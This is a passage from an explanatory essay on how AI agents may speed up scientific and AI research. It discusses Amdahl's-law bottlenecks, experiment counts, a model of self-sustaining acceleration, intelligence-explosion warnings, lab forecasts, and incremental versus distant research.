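| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster, making that work instant adds almost nothing to the overall speedup, while automating another 15% of the work more than triples it. The 26% in the first row is the share of AI research that Anthropic says Claude leads. If that research also took up 26% of working time, automating it completely would make the whole about 1.4 times faster. However, its share of working time may be quite different, and AI also speeds up work that people lead.

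Kapoor and Narayanan apply the law to AI research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect rapid progress on narrow goals with a clear score, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress in general. They also warn that some bottlenecks become apparent only once others are removed. For example, the importance of power supplies became clear only after companies began investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

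OpenAI's account of its work partly fits this picture. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, although this is weak evidence that agents did little of the planning, because a plan can be short even when an agent does all of it. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

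Amdahl's law describes a single project with a fixed list of steps, so it can understate what a laboratory gains. If the 20 slow days are spent waiting for cells to grow, a laboratory with enough incubators can run 100 projects at once. Each still takes 20.8 days, but the laboratory finishes far more of them in a year. If an expert has to work throughout those 20 days, extra incubators don't help, and the expert can finish only about five times as many projects as before.

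AI might also remove some of the slow steps. If better predictions let the laboratory skip half of its tests, testing takes 10 days instead of 20, and the project is 9.3 times as fast instead of 4.8 times.

On this view, fields whose slow steps are short or can run in parallel would gain first. Drug development would gain later, since a trial may need to follow patients for five years. Mathematics should do well, but the time people need to read proofs may become the slow step, as it already has with the Riemann proof that nobody has fully read.

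### Can better reasoning replace experiments?

Some people argue that there is a limit to how many experiments even a very good reasoner could skip, because researchers develop their judgement by running experiments. A researcher who senses that a result is too good to be true, or that a method won't work on larger models, has usually seen similar cases go wrong. Much of that judgement is specific to one field. A language model can pick up some of it from papers, but papers leave out most failures.

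A researcher choosing among 1,000 equally likely explanations starts with about 10 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no test provides at most 1 bit of information, so even a perfect reasoner needs about ten tests. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it provides at most 0.53 bits, and the reasoner needs about 19 tests.

But someone who checked the explanations one by one would need about 500 tests on average, even without errors. Better reasoning therefore cuts the number of experiments by 98% in this example, though it can't eliminate them. Prior knowledge could lower the number further by ruling out some explanations at the start, and an accurate simulation could replace some of the physical tests. The minimum number of experiments may be far below the number that people run today.

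AI researchers run many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its models. The Decoder reports that two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. This evidence isn't enough to work out how many of those experiments a better researcher could have avoided.

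There is little direct evidence on whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing for experiments. One earlier study tried to estimate this, but its results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

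Some evidence suggests that models are acquiring judgement. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But the comparison involved choosing the next step in someone else's project, which is easier than rescuing your own, and the agents in the shadow evaluations were poor at rescuing theirs.

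AI systems also have the advantage that a company can give the lessons from one agent's failed experiment to thousands of others, while a scientist's experience is hard to pass on. If judgement does come mainly from experiments, fields with quick tests and records of failed experiments will gain first. AI companies have both, and the yeast laboratory, which checks new hypotheses against its failed predictions, is a small example in biology.

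### Will AI research speed itself up?

These disagreements matter most in AI research, because progress there would also produce better agents for every other field. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help people find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster even though the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. In their model, it happens if

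r · u · c > 1

The first factor, r, is the return to research, or the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is estimated at about 1, since efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor, c, is how strongly a model's capabilities respond to better algorithms. It is estimated at 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

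The middle factor, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on that index. With the other two values fixed, u has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15% per point.

To estimate u roughly, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. If the older model had no effect on productivity, a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

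That suggests that AI research isn't yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, but small changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. This would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. That 9% is also an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the average over those eight would be 19% per point.

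Cunningham and colleagues, however, think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Making engineers more productive also doesn't raise research output in the same proportion, because research needs computing as well as labour.

The acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost $50 million each. If AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls to about $50 million and stays there until AI can improve the other stage too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and it follows the same logic as Amdahl's law. In a note published by METR, two of them write that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

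In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, published a more urgent warning with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their argument. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems, but companies could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of an automated researcher in parallel. Hinton and his co-authors say preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome diminishing returns and the slowdown from tasks that are hard to automate, compressing years of progress into months.

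They also present tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). But they acknowledge that limited computing, diminishing returns, problems with automation or slow training runs could prevent the explosion (Olson, 2026, *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*). For example, a million extra researchers would help much less if they all had to wait for the same processors.

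Slow training runs matter because they lengthen the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to build its successor. Suppose the first system needs 12 months, the next needs six, and each later one needs half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit into 24 months, so capabilities could in principle rise without limit by a fixed date. That is impossible if every training run takes at least two months, although progress could still be extremely fast. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people have neglected generation time, and that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless generation time rapidly approaches zero.

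In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey (2025) reports in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. OpenAI now says that, by its own measurements, it has reached the first goal, and it has set March 2028 as the date for the second.

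Those goals are further apart than the dates suggest. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Reaching the first goal is therefore only weak evidence that the company will reach the second on time.

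Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, METR reported forecasts of whether effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Both sets of forecasts could be reasonable, since a system might be able to build a successor without doing it much faster than people. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast the path of automated AI research, and that most of this evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

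### What happens to incremental and distant work?

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They write that many observers, including Karpathy and Tao, think agents contribute to advanced research but take only the low-hanging fruit. If the robot's reach never improves, it will clear the lower branches and then stop contributing. If each new model reaches a little higher, agents could keep contributing for years. It would be hard to tell from outside which of the two was happening.

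Agents could make distant ideas a smaller share of research while increasing their number. Suppose a laboratory produces 90 incremental results and 10 distant ones a year, and its staff spend half their time on each kind. Agents then take over the incremental work and produce 900 results a year. If the staff spend the freed time on distant work, they might produce 20 results instead of 10, although the distant share falls from 10% to about 2%. If they have to spend that time checking the agents' results, they still produce only 10 distant ones.

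A good verifier could therefore lead to more distant work even in fields where agents never produce distant ideas, because it gives people time to look for them. This would happen only if people used the time that way, but the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey preferred ideas close to their own.

In parts of mathematics, agents could also reach some distant ideas by brute force. In laboratory sciences, they would more likely fill the available equipment with small variations on known work, unless somebody reserves part of it for riskier experiments. These small variations could still improve the agents' judgement if laboratories record the failures. But an agent trained on thousands of adjustments to one kind of network may have learned little about when to abandon that kind of network.
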